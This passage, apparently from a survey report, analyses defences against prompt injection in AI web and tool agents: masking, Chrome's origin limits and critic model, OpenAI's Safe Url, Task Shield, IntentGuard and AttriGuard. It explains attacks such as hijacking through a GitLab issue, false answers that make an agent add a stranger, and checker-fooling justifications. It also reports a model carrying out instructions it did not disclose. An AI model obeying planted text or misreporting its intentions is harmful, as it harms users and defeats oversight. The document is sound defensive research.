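The utility tests contained no attacks. For a separate security test, Nikolić and colleagues used WASP's 12 attacker goals on GitLab, such as deleting a project or making a profile public. WASP's original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the team used stronger attacks. They also changed the user's task so that the agent needed information from the issue's description, which contained the attack. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025.

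| Defence | Attack success | User's task completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 ± 8% | 97 ± 5% |
| WASP's prompt defence | 8 ± 8% | 100 ± 0% |
| Masking | 0 ± 0% | 100 ± 0% |
| Masking, with the issue's description mislabelled as trusted | 6 ± 5% | Not reported |

Zero successful attacks is the expected result, since the planted text never reached the agent. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because if each attack had a 17% chance of success, an undefended agent would get through all 12 unharmed about one time in nine. Chow and colleagues also recorded no successful attacks against masking in 48 WASP cases on GitLab, but their undefended agent with the same model had none either. The case for masking therefore rests mainly on the argument that an agent can't be misled by text it never reads, and the tests mostly confirm that the software worked as intended.

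The last row matters more, because nothing in the design establishes what happens when a label is wrong. Nikolić and colleagues conclude that one mislabelled element reduces masking to roughly the level of a prompt defence, which is still better than no defence. They suggest the agent did better than the undefended one because its instructions still warned it about malicious content.

The error ranges overlap too much to support that ordering. The attack success rate runs from 9% to 25% for the undefended agent, from 0% to 16% for the prompt defence and from 1% to 11% for the mislabelled page. With only 12 attacker goals, one extra success in a pass through all of them raises the rate by about eight percentage points, which is most of the difference between the undefended agent and the prompt defence. A mislabelled page could be safer than a prompt defence, about as safe, or somewhat less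 safe, but the data do show that it can let attacks through.

The experiment also provides little evidence of what an adaptive attacker could achieve after finding the unmasked element. The agent is then reading the attacker's text directly, and its only protection is a warning in the prompt. Nasr and colleagues broke defences of that kind with adaptive attacks.

### Labelling pages without the owner's help

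Most owners have not labelled their pages, so Nikolić and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it for them. If the model saw the full page, instructions planted in a review could cause it to label that review as trusted. A program therefore first replaces every piece of text with a note of its length, anonymises links and image names, and deletes scripts. This leaves the types of elements, their class names and how they nest.

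Claude Sonnet 4.5 received this skeleton, a short description of the site and some examples of untrusted content. It returned rules for finding untrusted elements, then looked for missed elements in two further rounds. Nikolić and colleagues compared the results with their hand-made labels on three sites. They counted types of elements, such as "review text", rather than individual elements.

| Site | Correctly masked | Masked unnecessarily | Missed | F1 score |
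|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.997 |
| Booking.com | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 0.879 |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 0.840 |

The percentages are shares of all the types either the model or the people marked as untrusted, so on GitLab the model missed about one in ten of the types it should have masked (8.5 out of 80.9). Booking.com was hard because most of its class names are meaningless strings, but the model could still infer a lot from the layout and a few descriptive tags.

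Nikolić and colleagues describe these scores as high, and for many purposes they would be. But the F1 score is a poor guide to security. With $TP$ for correct masks, $FP$ for unnecessary ones and $FN$ for misses, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

so an unnecessary mask and a miss lower it equally. Their consequences are very different. If the system masks a harmless heading, the agent may have to ask an extra question or, at worst, fail the task. If it misses a comment field, strangers can write directly into the agent's input. Attackers also choose where to write, so a field that makes up a tiny part of the page can receive all of the attacks.

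*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also notes, of its own automatic labelling, that an F1 score of 95% still leaves room for one critical mistake. Its system leaves the page's text in place, and a model labels elements from the outermost inwards, seeing only the current element and those that contain it. Once the model labels an element as untrusted, everything inside inherits the label, so a heading such as "Reviews" can lead it to mark the whole section as untrusted before it reads any review.

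The paper's survey of 5,664 real pages gives some support to the idea that a page's structure reveals where strangers' content begins. Language models marked 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on these pages. Only 1,086 of the pieces contained something an agent could click or fill in, and in all but 94 of those, a structural clue came first. However, the models may have made mistakes in their marking.

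Villa and colleagues also compared six models' labels with a human expert's on 20 pages. GPT-5.4-nano was the most cautious. The expert would have allowed 98.7% of the elements it let the agent see or use, but the model also hid about 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed. That trade is sensible if showing the agent untrusted content is much worse than hiding safe content.

Seip and colleagues take this reasoning further with SA-CUA, which starts with the whole screen masked and uses rules to reveal the parts it can trust. A region that no rule covers stays hidden, so an incomplete set of rules makes the agent less useful but not less secure. A rule that reveals too much would still be dangerous. To reduce that risk, a model proposes rules from a text-free skeleton and then checks them against the real text, a step that can only withdraw trust.

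Using the model Qwen3.8-27B, Seip and colleagues found that their own automatic labelling missed no untrusted free text, while that of Nikolić and colleagues missed 44.1%. The 44.1% is not directly comparable with the misses in the table, because Seip and colleagues used a different model and a broader definition of user-generated content. But it suggests that the good results on three well-known sites may not carry over to other models and settings. Until automatic labels are close to perfect, masking that relies on them reduces risk but does not provide the guarantee.

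### False answers that fit the type

Even with perfect labels, the quarantined reader reads the attacker's text, which can make it return "true" when the right answer is "false". The agent can't detect the error because both are valid answers.

Some of these attacks are hard to carry out. To check whether a product's reviews are mostly positive, the agent sends each review separately to the quarantined reader, which has no memory of the others. A planted review can then falsify only the answer about itself, so an attacker would need to control a large share of the reviews to change the overall result.

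Choosing one item from a list is more dangerous. Nikolić and colleagues imagine a user who asks the agent to invite a colleague, Marko, to a repository (a project's store of code and files) called "dotfiles". The repository names are masked, so the agent goes down the list and asks the quarantined reader whether each one is named "dotfiles". If the reader wrongly returns "true" for an attacker's repository, the agent stops there and invites Marko to it.

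In the other example, the user wants to add "stefan01" to a project as a developer. The agent searches for the name and checks the masked results one by one, but a check that wrongly returns "true" makes it add a stranger instead. Both examples are outcome manipulation, because the agent performs the requested operation on the wrong target. The harm can still be as serious as in a hijacking, since the stranger gets a developer's access to the project.

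Nikolić and colleagues found these cases by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 play an attacker who could dictate every typed answer, and examining what that attacker could achieve on GitLab. Most of what the attacker could do only wasted the agent's effort, for example by making it repeat an action that had already worked. The two cases above were the only ones they considered relevant to security. A real attacker would have to anticipate the user's task and mislead the quarantined reader using only the name of a repository or account. The researchers did not test whether anyone could do this in practice.

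A later paper, also with Egor Zverev as a lead author, gave an attacker the same power on a set of 28 linked websites. Depending on the model, 4.6–6.8% of attacks succeeded against masking. Because the attacker could choose the answers outright, these rates indicate how much damage false answers could do on those sites, not how often a planted comment would work.

Nikolić and colleagues propose several remedies but leave them for future work. One is to ask about all the items in a list at once and treat more than one "true" as a sign of tampering. In the "dotfiles" example, the answer for the genuine repository would also be "true", so the agent would notice the conflict. This only works if the genuine item is in the list, and two items that legitimately match would cause a false alarm.

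They also suggest setting security policies for particular actions and asking the user to confirm sensitive ones. Another proposal is an "untrusted mode", in which the agent can read a hidden element but loses some of its abilities, such as leaving the page. SPIDES similarly lets its agent reveal a hidden value, but from then on the agent needs the user's approval for any click or form submission on a trusted site, because the value may have influenced the agent.

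Choudhary and colleagues see a weakness in masking: it does not limit how an answer can affect the agent's later choices. Their agent must write a short program for each action before it sees any answers. The program restricts each answer to changing specific things, such as the text to type into a field. This would not help with "dotfiles", where the program would have to use the answer to pick a repository. They also acknowledge that their system does not ensure that answers are correct.

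SA-CUA checks a value from a masked region before the agent can use it in an important action. A component that has not seen the value uses trusted sources, such as the user's request, to work out what to expect, and ordinary code then compares the two. When the user has given the exact name, as with "dotfiles" or "stefan01", the comparison needs no model that an attacker could mislead.

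## Google Chrome: limiting which sites an agent can read and act on

Masking needs someone to label each page first, but a browser already knows which website every page came from. Google uses this information to limit the AI agent in Chrome. The agent, called auto browse, launched in January 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini models and can compare products, book travel and fill in forms on sites where the user is logged in. Parker (2025) described its defences a month before the launch, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

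Parker, from Chrome's security team, says planted instructions can come from malicious sites, third-party content embedded in a page, and user-generated content such as reviews. Limiting the agent to certain sites can help with the first two but does little about reviews and comments on a site the agent needs. So Chrome also has a second model check each action and asks the user to approve sensitive ones.

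### Web origins

The limits apply to web origins. Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, defines an origin as a scheme, host and port. For GitLab's public website, the scheme is HTTPS, the host is gitlab.com and the port is 443, the default for HTTPS. Two pages share an origin if all three match, even if the rest of their addresses differ. An issue that a stranger opens on GitLab therefore has the same origin as the user's GitLab profile settings, while the user's bank has a different one.

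Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script on one origin generally can't read pages from another, so a malicious site in one tab can't read the user's email in another. An agent that can use every tab undermines this protection, because the malicious site could mislead it into opening the email and sending the contents to the attacker.

### Agent Origin Sets

Google's remedy, Agent Origin Sets, keeps two lists of origins for each session. The agent can only read pages from the read-only set $R$, but it can also click and type on pages from the read-writable set $W$. It can take in data from $R \cup W$ but pass it on only to $W$.

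Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. Its permissions might look like this:

| Origin | Read | Click and type |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe site | Yes | No |
| Grocery shop | Yes | Yes |
| Advertiser with a banner on the recipe page | No | No |
| User's bank, open in another tab | No | No |

A malicious comment on the recipe page could not make this agent open the bank's site, but it might still make the agent add the wrong groceries to the cart.

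The agent cannot add origins to the lists by itself. It proposes an origin, and before Chrome opens the page, a separate gating function that sees no untrusted web content decides whether the task calls for that origin. Chrome also vets the new origin when a page, rather than the agent, starts the navigation. Users can share other pages with the agent, but the agent still needs approval to add an origin. For tools outside the web, Chrome similarly separates calls that read from calls that write.

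The browser can enforce the lists strictly, but deciding what belongs on them takes judgement. Parker describes the check on new pages as a variant of the model that vets actions, but gives no criteria for relevance. A bank is easy to reject during a search for recipes, but an unfamiliar shop is much harder when the user wants the lowest price anywhere online, because almost any shop is relevant, including one an attacker runs.

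Opening a page can also leak data, since a misled agent could put private information in the address, which the site receives. Chrome therefore applies a fixed rule to addresses the model writes, allowing only known, public ones.

A single page can combine several origins. An advertisement often sits in an iframe, a window within the page that loads content from elsewhere. If the frame's origin is unrelated to the task, Chrome leaves the frame out of what the model receives, although the user still sees it. This resembles masking but needs no labels from the site's owner. However, the protection depends on how the site is built. Chrome would hide from the model comments that an unrelated outside service supplies in a frame, but not comments that the site puts directly in its own page.

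Parker wrote that Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, because the right balance was hard to find before seeing how the limits affected real tasks. That version had no read-only set, meaning sites that the agent may read but not act on. In August, Berschadski (2026) repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to relevant origins, but did not mention whether Google had added the read-only set.

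In a settings file from Chromium (2025), part of the browser's public code, checks on navigation between origins and a prompt before sensitive sites were both on by default as of June 2026. A third setting, which requires confirmation for any new origin, was off. According to comments in a companion file from Chromium (2025), this confirmation can come from a server or from the user, and a trial mode only logs the server's answer. Google can change such settings remotely, so the defaults don't show which checks users get.

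### A second model that vets each action

Google calls the model that chooses auto browse's actions a planner, but the model reads web pages, so this report classes auto browse as a reactive agent. Google trains the model on known attacks and prompts it to prefer the user's instructions over anything on the page. A classifier also scans each page for injections and blocks actions based on content it flags. Parker acknowledges that the model remains inherently vulnerable and that the classifier will miss some attacks.

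A separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks each proposed action before Chrome carries it out. In the notation of the first section, the agent proposes $a_t$, and the critic computes

$$C(g, d(a_t)) \in \{\text{approve}, \text{reject}\}$$

where $d(a_t)$ is metadata describing the action. The critic needs the user's goal $g$ to judge whether the action serves it, but it does not receive the unfiltered page $o_t$. If it rejects an action, Chrome blocks that action and the agent gets feedback so that it can try another plan. After repeated rejections, the agent can hand control back to the user.

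Parker credits the idea partly to CaMeL and to the split between a planner and a quarantined reader. In those designs, the isolated model chooses the actions, but in Chrome it is a critic that can only reject actions the exposed model proposes. Chrome's approach lets the agent respond to unexpected pages, but an injection can still influence every proposal the critic receives.

For the same reason, Parker claims only that the web cannot poison the critic *directly*. Google has not published which details the metadata includes. If they include an address or the text for a form, those details come from a model that may have just read the attacker's instructions.

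Withholding the page also limits what the critic can judge. If a user wants the best-reviewed headphones under $100, a planted review could steer the agent towards the wrong pair. The agent would propose adding headphones to the cart, as the user asked, and the critic couldn't read the reviews to see that the choice was bad. The critic should therefore work better against hijacking than against outcome manipulation. Parker recommends it for two threats, hijacking and data theft. DeAction, a research system covered in a later section, is built around a similar check.

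### Confirmation prompts

Some steps also need the user. On the help page for auto browse, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, users learn that they may have to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. Chrome aims to request approval before it:

- starts a task
- sends a message
- changes the user's data
- submits a web form
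- schedules an event
- opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data

It also needs permission to sign in through Google's password manager, which never gives the model the password.

Some of Chrome's confirmation prompts follow fixed rules, so an injection cannot suppress them. For example, Chrome checks a site against a list of sensitive sites before opening it. Other prompts depend on Chrome recognising that an action is consequential. Parker describes these more cautiously, writing that the agent "will try to pause" before purchases and messages.

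Kanchwala warns in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that a habit of tapping "yes" also defeats the safeguard. According to Google's help page, subscribers to its Ultra plan get up to 200 tasks a day. Anyone who used them all would have to approve 200 plans, in addition to any sensitive steps.

Even a careful user may not know enough to object. In the headphones example, the user would reach the payment page with a plausible product in the cart and no sign that the agent had added it because of a planted review.

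### The GitLab example

Agent Origin Sets do not stop the attack in the GitLab example, where an issue's description asks the agent to make the user's profile public. The agent has to read and type on gitlab.com to post its comment, so that origin must be in the read-writable set. The description is part of the page, so Chrome does not hide it as it would an unrelated frame. The profile settings are also on gitlab.com, so the whole attack takes place within one permitted origin, and stopping it depends on the critic and the prompts.

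They would still limit what other attacks in the same description could achieve. Unless the gating function made a mistake, the agent could not access the user's bank account or send a private file to the attacker's website. But GitLab users often have both private and public projects, and an agent could copy text from a private project into a public issue without leaving the origin.

Origins have worked well as a boundary for scripts because a well-built site displays text from users without running it as code. A language model has no such safeguard, so a comment on a site the agent is allowed to read can influence the agent.

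If the metadata made clear what the agent was doing, the critic would probably reject the change to the profile because it is unrelated to posting a comment. If the metadata for the final step described only a click on a "Save" button, the critic would have much less information to judge by. Chrome should also ask the user, because the change modifies the user's data and probably submits a web form. Posting the comment also submits a form, so the user would see an unexpected prompt in addition to the one they expected.

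Chrome may well stop this attack, but only if a model or the user decides correctly. Masking would hide the description whatever either of them decided, and ceLLMate and COBRA, covered later, could let an agent post comments but not edit profiles.

### No published results

Google has not published measurements of how much these defences reduce attacks. Its automated tests generate malicious sites and calculate an unpublished attack success rate, which Parker says engineers use to judge each change. The tests prioritise attacks delivered through user content on social media or through advertisements, and attacks that could do lasting harm. *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that the team was adjusting the defences based on real use and had built more attack datasets. Neither the summary nor Berschadski gives figures.

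This makes it impossible to tell which layer stops the most attacks, or whether the critic adds much protection beyond the training and the classifier. Google also hasn't published how often the critic rejects legitimate actions. Rejecting too many would make the agent tiresome to use and give Google a reason to loosen the critic.

Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious failure. According to The Hacker News (2025), the reward covers attacks that make the agent act without confirmation, steal data without giving the user a real chance to refuse, or bypass a defence that should have stopped them. Google therefore treats the user's approval as part of the defence.

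Google is making the agent available to more people. Dsilva (2026), in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android*, announced it in August for paying Android users in the United States, and Google had extended it to India by mid-October. On December 4, McNeal (2026), in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*, reported that subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan in both countries were getting it too. On its help page, Google calls the feature experimental and warns that the safeguards do not guarantee protection. It also holds users responsible for whatever the agent does, including unexpected purchases.

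### OpenAI's limits on what an agent can send

OpenAI has a similar agent in its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, and also assumes that some attacks will get through. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the company's software limits the refunds. OpenAI doubts that filters can solve the problem, because spotting a sophisticated injection is like spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 resembled an ordinary office email and worked 50% of the time in tests with a particular user request.

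OpenAI analyses attacks in terms of sources and sinks, an approach from conventional software security. A source is a way to influence the agent, such as a web page, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both. A browsing agent can hardly avoid reading web pages, so it makes sense to control the sinks.

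One such control, Safe Url, is designed to detect when the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the step and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url covers navigation and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research tool. Applications the agent creates in ChatGPT run in a sandbox, which can detect unexpected communications and ask for the user's consent.

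Agent Origin Sets restrict an agent based on whether a site is relevant to its task, while Safe Url checks what information would leave. A leak to a relevant site might therefore get past Chrome's origin limits but trigger Safe Url. The GitLab attack would probably trigger neither, because an agent can make a profile public without visiting a new site or sending anything from the conversation to a third party. OpenAI says more broadly that potentially dangerous actions should not happen silently, but it describes no specific check for a changed setting on a site the agent is already using.

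OpenAI also gives no figure for how much its defences reduce attacks. It reports that most of the attacks it knows about fail because the model refuses, but this is weak evidence, since it may not hear about the attacks that succeed. Like Google, OpenAI searches for weaknesses automatically. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to find them.

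The refund limit in OpenAI's comparison is stricter than anything Safe Url or Agent Origin Sets can impose on the GitLab agent. A company can cap refunds because its software has a specific refund operation with an amount to check. On most websites, a browser agent acts by clicking and typing, and Chrome has to infer from these actions whether the agent is posting a comment or changing a profile.

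## Task Shield: checking each instruction against the user's goal

An agent's actions are easier to check when it uses named tools, such as "read calendar" or "send email", instead of clicks. *The Task Shield* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for agents that use such tools. The defence compares every instruction the agent encounters, and every tool call it proposes, with what the user asked for. It treats anything that doesn't serve the user's goals as a possible attack, even if it looks harmless.

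### Extraction, scoring and feedback

Task Shield adds checks to an ordinary reactive agent. A language model reads each message from the user, the agent and the tools, and extracts the instructions in it. In the main tests, this was the same model that ran the agent. The instructions in the user's message become a list of goals, $T_u$. From tool output, such as an email or a web page, the model extracts anything someone could act on, even if it is implied or nested inside another instruction. Jia and colleagues deliberately made this step over-inclusive, because an instruction that the model misses never gets checked.

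The model then compares each instruction or tool call $e$ with each goal $t$ and returns a score $s(e,t)$ between 0 and 1. A direct contribution scores 1, a useful intermediate step scores something in between, and an irrelevant instruction scores 0. The details of a tool call count too, so an email to Bob should score 0 if the user asked for an email to Alice. Task Shield adds up the scores:

$$S(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} s(e,t), \qquad e \text{ is misaligned if and only if } S(e) = 0$$

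An instruction passes if its total score is positive. An early version asked the model for a plain yes or no, but the model sometimes rejected legitimate preparatory steps. A graded score lets the model give partial credit to steps such as checking which rooms are free before booking one.

If the total is zero, Task Shield sends the agent feedback that identifies the instruction, warns that it may lead away from the task and repeats the user's goals. Task Shield blocks a misaligned tool call, and the agent can try something else. When the misaligned instruction is in a tool's output, the agent still receives the whole output, with the warning attached. The attacker's text therefore reaches both the agent and the checker. Masking, by contrast, hides the text from the agent, and Chrome withholds the page from its critic.

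### The definition of task alignment

Jia and colleagues define a relation, $\text{ContributesTo}(e,t)$, which is true if $e$ helps achieve $t$ given the conversation so far. Let $A$ be the set of instructions in the agent's own messages, including its tool calls. The conversation is task-aligned if

$$\forall e \in A \;\; \exists t \in T_u : \text{ContributesTo}(e,t)$$

Everything the agent proposes must help with at least one thing the user asked for. Irrelevant instructions on a web page don't break this condition unless the agent adopts them.

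In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May and wants a summary of each. $T_u$ contains two goals, counting the appointments and summarising them. The agent proposes to read the calendar for that day, which scores 0.9, so the call goes ahead. One of the calendar entries contains a request to email some text to an outside address. The request scores 0 against both goals, and the agent gets a warning along with the entries. If the agent proposed the email anyway, $A$ would contain an instruction that serves neither goal, so the conversation would no longer be aligned and the check on tool calls should block the email.

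### Irrelevant instructions that look harmless

Judging relevance is useful because an instruction can be unwanted without looking malicious. Jia and colleagues imagine a user who asks for the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu. The menu's footer includes a note to provide full instructions and costs for every dish whenever someone asks about one. A filter that looks for threats would probably not flag the note, but following it would reveal information the user didn't request, raise costs and make the agent less predictable.

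The example also shows a weakness in the scoring rule. Instructions for every dish include those for carbonara, so a checker could reasonably give the note a small positive score, and any positive score passes. The checker's prompt is meant to prevent this by assigning 0 to anything "prominently unnecessary", but it leaves that judgment to the model.

Research on other defences supports the idea that detectors need to consider more than how text looks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, put two harmless, unrelated exam questions into one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained to resist injections with a method called StruQ refused 6% of the general-knowledge questions that came first and 90% of those that came second. Without that training, it refused 4% of the second questions. The model probably learned to associate that position with attacks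 because attacks in the training data usually come late in the prompt. Adding a single word common in attacks also raised false refusals by up to 50%.

Separate injection classifiers have similar problems. *AgentShield* (2026) reports that a classifier from ProtectAI flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish text and 75% of harmless Arabic text. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 70.7% of tasks under attack with no defence but only 1.1% with the same company's filter. With PIGuard, another filter designed to reduce false alarms, the agent still completed only 2.2%.

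Task Shield's judge may well respond to superficial cues too. The judge is a general-purpose language model that, unlike the classifiers, is given the user's goal, but none of this shows that it avoids the problem.

### Results on AgentDojo

Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo's 629 security cases, running each once. The main agent was the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They used three fixed attacks and four simpler defences, and took the undefended results from AgentDojo's published data. These are the results for the strongest attack:

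| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 50.1% | 69.1% |
| Delimiters around tool output | 41.7% | 55.6% | 72.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 67.3% | 84.5% |
| Injection detector | 8.0% | 21.1% | 41.2% |
| Tool filter | 6.8% | 56.3% | 72.2% |
| Task Shield | 2.1% | 69.8% | 73.2% |

The other two attacks succeeded less than 6% of the time even without a defence, and Task Shield cut both to about 1% or less. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 27.2% to 2.2%, while utility without attacks stayed at 68.0%. All of these models are now old, so the scores are not estimates of how well Task Shield would work with current agents.

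The 2.1% corresponds to 13 successful attacks, nine of them in the banking tasks. In the Slack tasks, where the undefended agent was most vulnerable, the rate fell from 92.4% to 1.0%.

Some of Task Shield's benefit to utility may come from reminding the agent of its task. Simply repeating the user's request gave the highest utility without attacks, and Task Shield's feedback also repeats the user's goals. When Jia and colleagues removed the reminder in a GPT-4o-mini test on Slack, utility under attack fell from 50.5% to 43.8%. They describe this as a drop from 63.8%, but that figure belongs to a version that checks only tool output. The paper also gives two values, 64.8% and 50.5%, for what appears to be the same GPT-4o test on Slack, so its utility figures warrant some caution.

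The version that checks only tool output is faster than the full system but stops fewer attacks. In the same Slack test, it let through 4.8% of attacks, compared with 1.0% for the full system. It took a median of 19 seconds per conversation, compared with 63 for the full system and 6 for the undefended agent. Jia and colleagues recommend it when resources are limited.

The tool filter from the first section needs even less computation because it runs only once per task. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reanalysed AgentDojo's published GPT-4o runs on 76 tasks. It reports a 6.5% attack success rate for the filter, with no loss of utility, and concludes that a model-written list of allowed tools provides much of the benefit of more elaborate checks. On AgentDojo, Task Shield therefore has an attack success rate a few percentage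 points lower than such a list, and higher utility under attack.

### Later tests, false alarms and cost

*Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Task Shield with other defences on two further benchmarks, using GPT-4o. On Agent Security Bench, Task Shield cut the average attack success rate from 31.0% to 0.3%. On InjecAgent, the rate fell from 2.7% to zero, but this shows little because the undefended agent was already fairly safe.

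Ji and colleagues' AgentDojo results are less useful as a retest because some of the figures were probably reused from the original paper by Jia and colleagues. For the three attacks in that paper, the rates match to two decimal places, both with and without Task Shield, even though Ji and colleagues name a later version of GPT-4o.

Ji and colleagues found that, with no attack present, Task Shield raised false alarms in 75% of office tasks, 45% of travel tasks, 19% of Slack tasks and 12.5% of banking tasks. Yet the agent completed 83.5% of tasks with Task Shield and 80.4% without it. They attribute this to the feedback, because a false alarm makes the agent reconsider but doesn't end the task. This is an advantage over a filter that deletes text or stops the agent, but the advantage would be much smaller if every alarm went to a person for approval.

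The checks also greatly increase token use. Ji and colleagues measured an average of about 501,000 tokens per task, 62 times as many as the undefended agent used. In their preprint, *The Task Shield* (2024), Jia and colleagues wrote that the cost of model queries had limited their tests to one benchmark and one family of models. They suggest that smaller, specialised models could take over the extraction.

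### When the user delegates the decision

Task alignment works best when the user's request specifies what the agent should do. Jia and colleagues also consider a user who writes "Complete my to-do list tasks". A tool returns two items, paying the electricity bill and buying groceries, and both pass because they contribute to the user's goal. If a stranger could add to the list, a third item asking for a payment to the stranger would pass for the same reason. The checker is prompted to be cautious about instructions from tools, but that caution could lead it to reject the electricity bill as easily as the stranger's payment.

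Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured how much this kind of delegation matters. They sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three groups:

- **Fully specified:** the user names the action and its details, such as a new address to save.
- **Details left open:** the user names the action, but a file or message supplies the details, such as the amount of a bill.
- **Action left open:** the user tells the agent to do whatever some content asks.

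AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time when the action was open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. Filters helped against the fixed attack, but Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 46–54% of the time on open-action tasks against three filters. An attack can pass as ordinary data when the user has already agreed to follow the content.

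Three defences that restrict the agent's actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attack success at or below 11% in every group. For many open-action tasks, however, Progent and DRIFT allowed only tools that read information. This restriction blocks the attacker's payment, but it would presumably also prevent the agent from paying the electricity bill.

Ma and colleagues did not test Task Shield. The most similar defense they tested is DRIFT, which combines limits on tools with a model that judges whether instructions conflict with the user's task. With GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%, which is still low. With Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack from 70.2% to 45.6%.

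Most designers of other checks have responded by excluding full delegation from their guarantees. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the only secure option is for the user to mark the content as trusted. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) removed four full-delegation tasks from its version of AgentDojo, along with attacks that only affect the agent's text. Excluding full delegation seems fair, since no checker can enforce a limit the user never set. But a user who delegates to a shared list may not realise that strangers can edit it.

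He and colleagues still expect a defence to handle partial delegation. Their example is a user who asks the agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob otherwise. The page's language may determine which of the two gets the email, but nothing on the page can authorise an email to Carol. Task Shield should handle this well, because emailing Carol contributes to neither outcome the user allowed.

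### When the attack resembles a step in the task

A harder case is an attack that presents its request as a step towards the user's goal. One example is the bug report from the first section, whose steps for reproducing the bug would run a stranger's code. He et al. object that attackers can manipulate any check based on plausibility, since their text can supply a reason why the action seems necessary. Task Shield's zero rule makes the problem worse, because the attacker only has to make an action look as if it might help a little, not as if it is essential.

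Ji and colleagues found this kind of mistake in LlamaFirewall, another defence that uses a model to check alignment. A user had asked for a comparison of investment portfolios, and the misled agent tried to create an account. The checker described this as not directly related to the task, but approved it because an account might give access to useful data. According to Ji and colleagues, many of the attacks that got past Task Shield succeeded through similar errors.

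An attack can also keep the action the user asked for and change its details. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the request doesn't include the payee or the amount, so the checker can't compare the payment with anything the user wrote, and a payment to the attacker looks like what the user wanted. This may be why most of Task Shield's failures on AgentDojo were in banking, although Jia and colleagues don't break them down by cause.

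Jia and colleagues acknowledge that extraction and scoring can fail if the checking model is weak or an attacker probes it. Even a weak checker helped on Slack, where using GPT-3.5-turbo to check a GPT-4o agent cut attack success from 92.4% to 4.8%. But the test used fixed attacks, so this is little evidence of how well the checker would stop an attacker who tailors a request to the task.

### Asking what the agent intends, or why

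Two later defences don't rely mainly on judging whether an instruction is relevant. Kang and colleagues' IntentGuard makes the model list the instructions it intends to follow, at the start and end of its written reasoning. Ordinary code then searches the input for the text that best matches each one. If an intended instruction came from an untrusted source, IntentGuard either alerts the user or hides that text and runs the model again. If the agent is only summarising a professor's email, the homework submission instructions in it cause no alarm, because the agent doesn't intend to follow them.

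With Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo, IntentGuard cut the success rate of the strongest adaptive attack from 72.3% to 9.2%. It raised no false alarms on attack-free tasks and had no effect on their utility. However, it depends on the model reporting its intentions accurately. Of the instructions examined under that attack, the model carried out 10.9% without listing them, more than a third of all those it carried out. Kang and colleagues suggest training models to report their intentions more faithfully.

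AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, tests what caused each proposed tool call instead of relying on what the agent reports. It runs the agent again with the same history but rewrites the tools' output to be less commanding. For example, an order to send a report becomes a neutral statement that the text contains a request to send one. If the second run no longer produces an equivalent call, AttriGuard attributes the original call to the outside text and blocks the call.

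On AgentDojo, no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard, which used about twice as many tokens as the undefended agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 29.5–82.0% for the other defences in that test. He et al. do not claim a guarantee. AttriGuard also still relies on a judgement of relevance, because when both runs choose the same tool with different details, as with the bill, a language model decides whether the call fits the user's task.

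### How much a good AgentDojo score means

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, question whether the benchmarks are hard enough to tell good defences from mediocre ones. They built a "sanitizer", a language model that receives the user's task and rewrites each tool's output to remove anything that looks like an injection. The sanitizer is much simpler than Task Shield, yet no attack succeeded against it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The agent completed 69.2% of tasks under attack, almost the same as with Task Shield.

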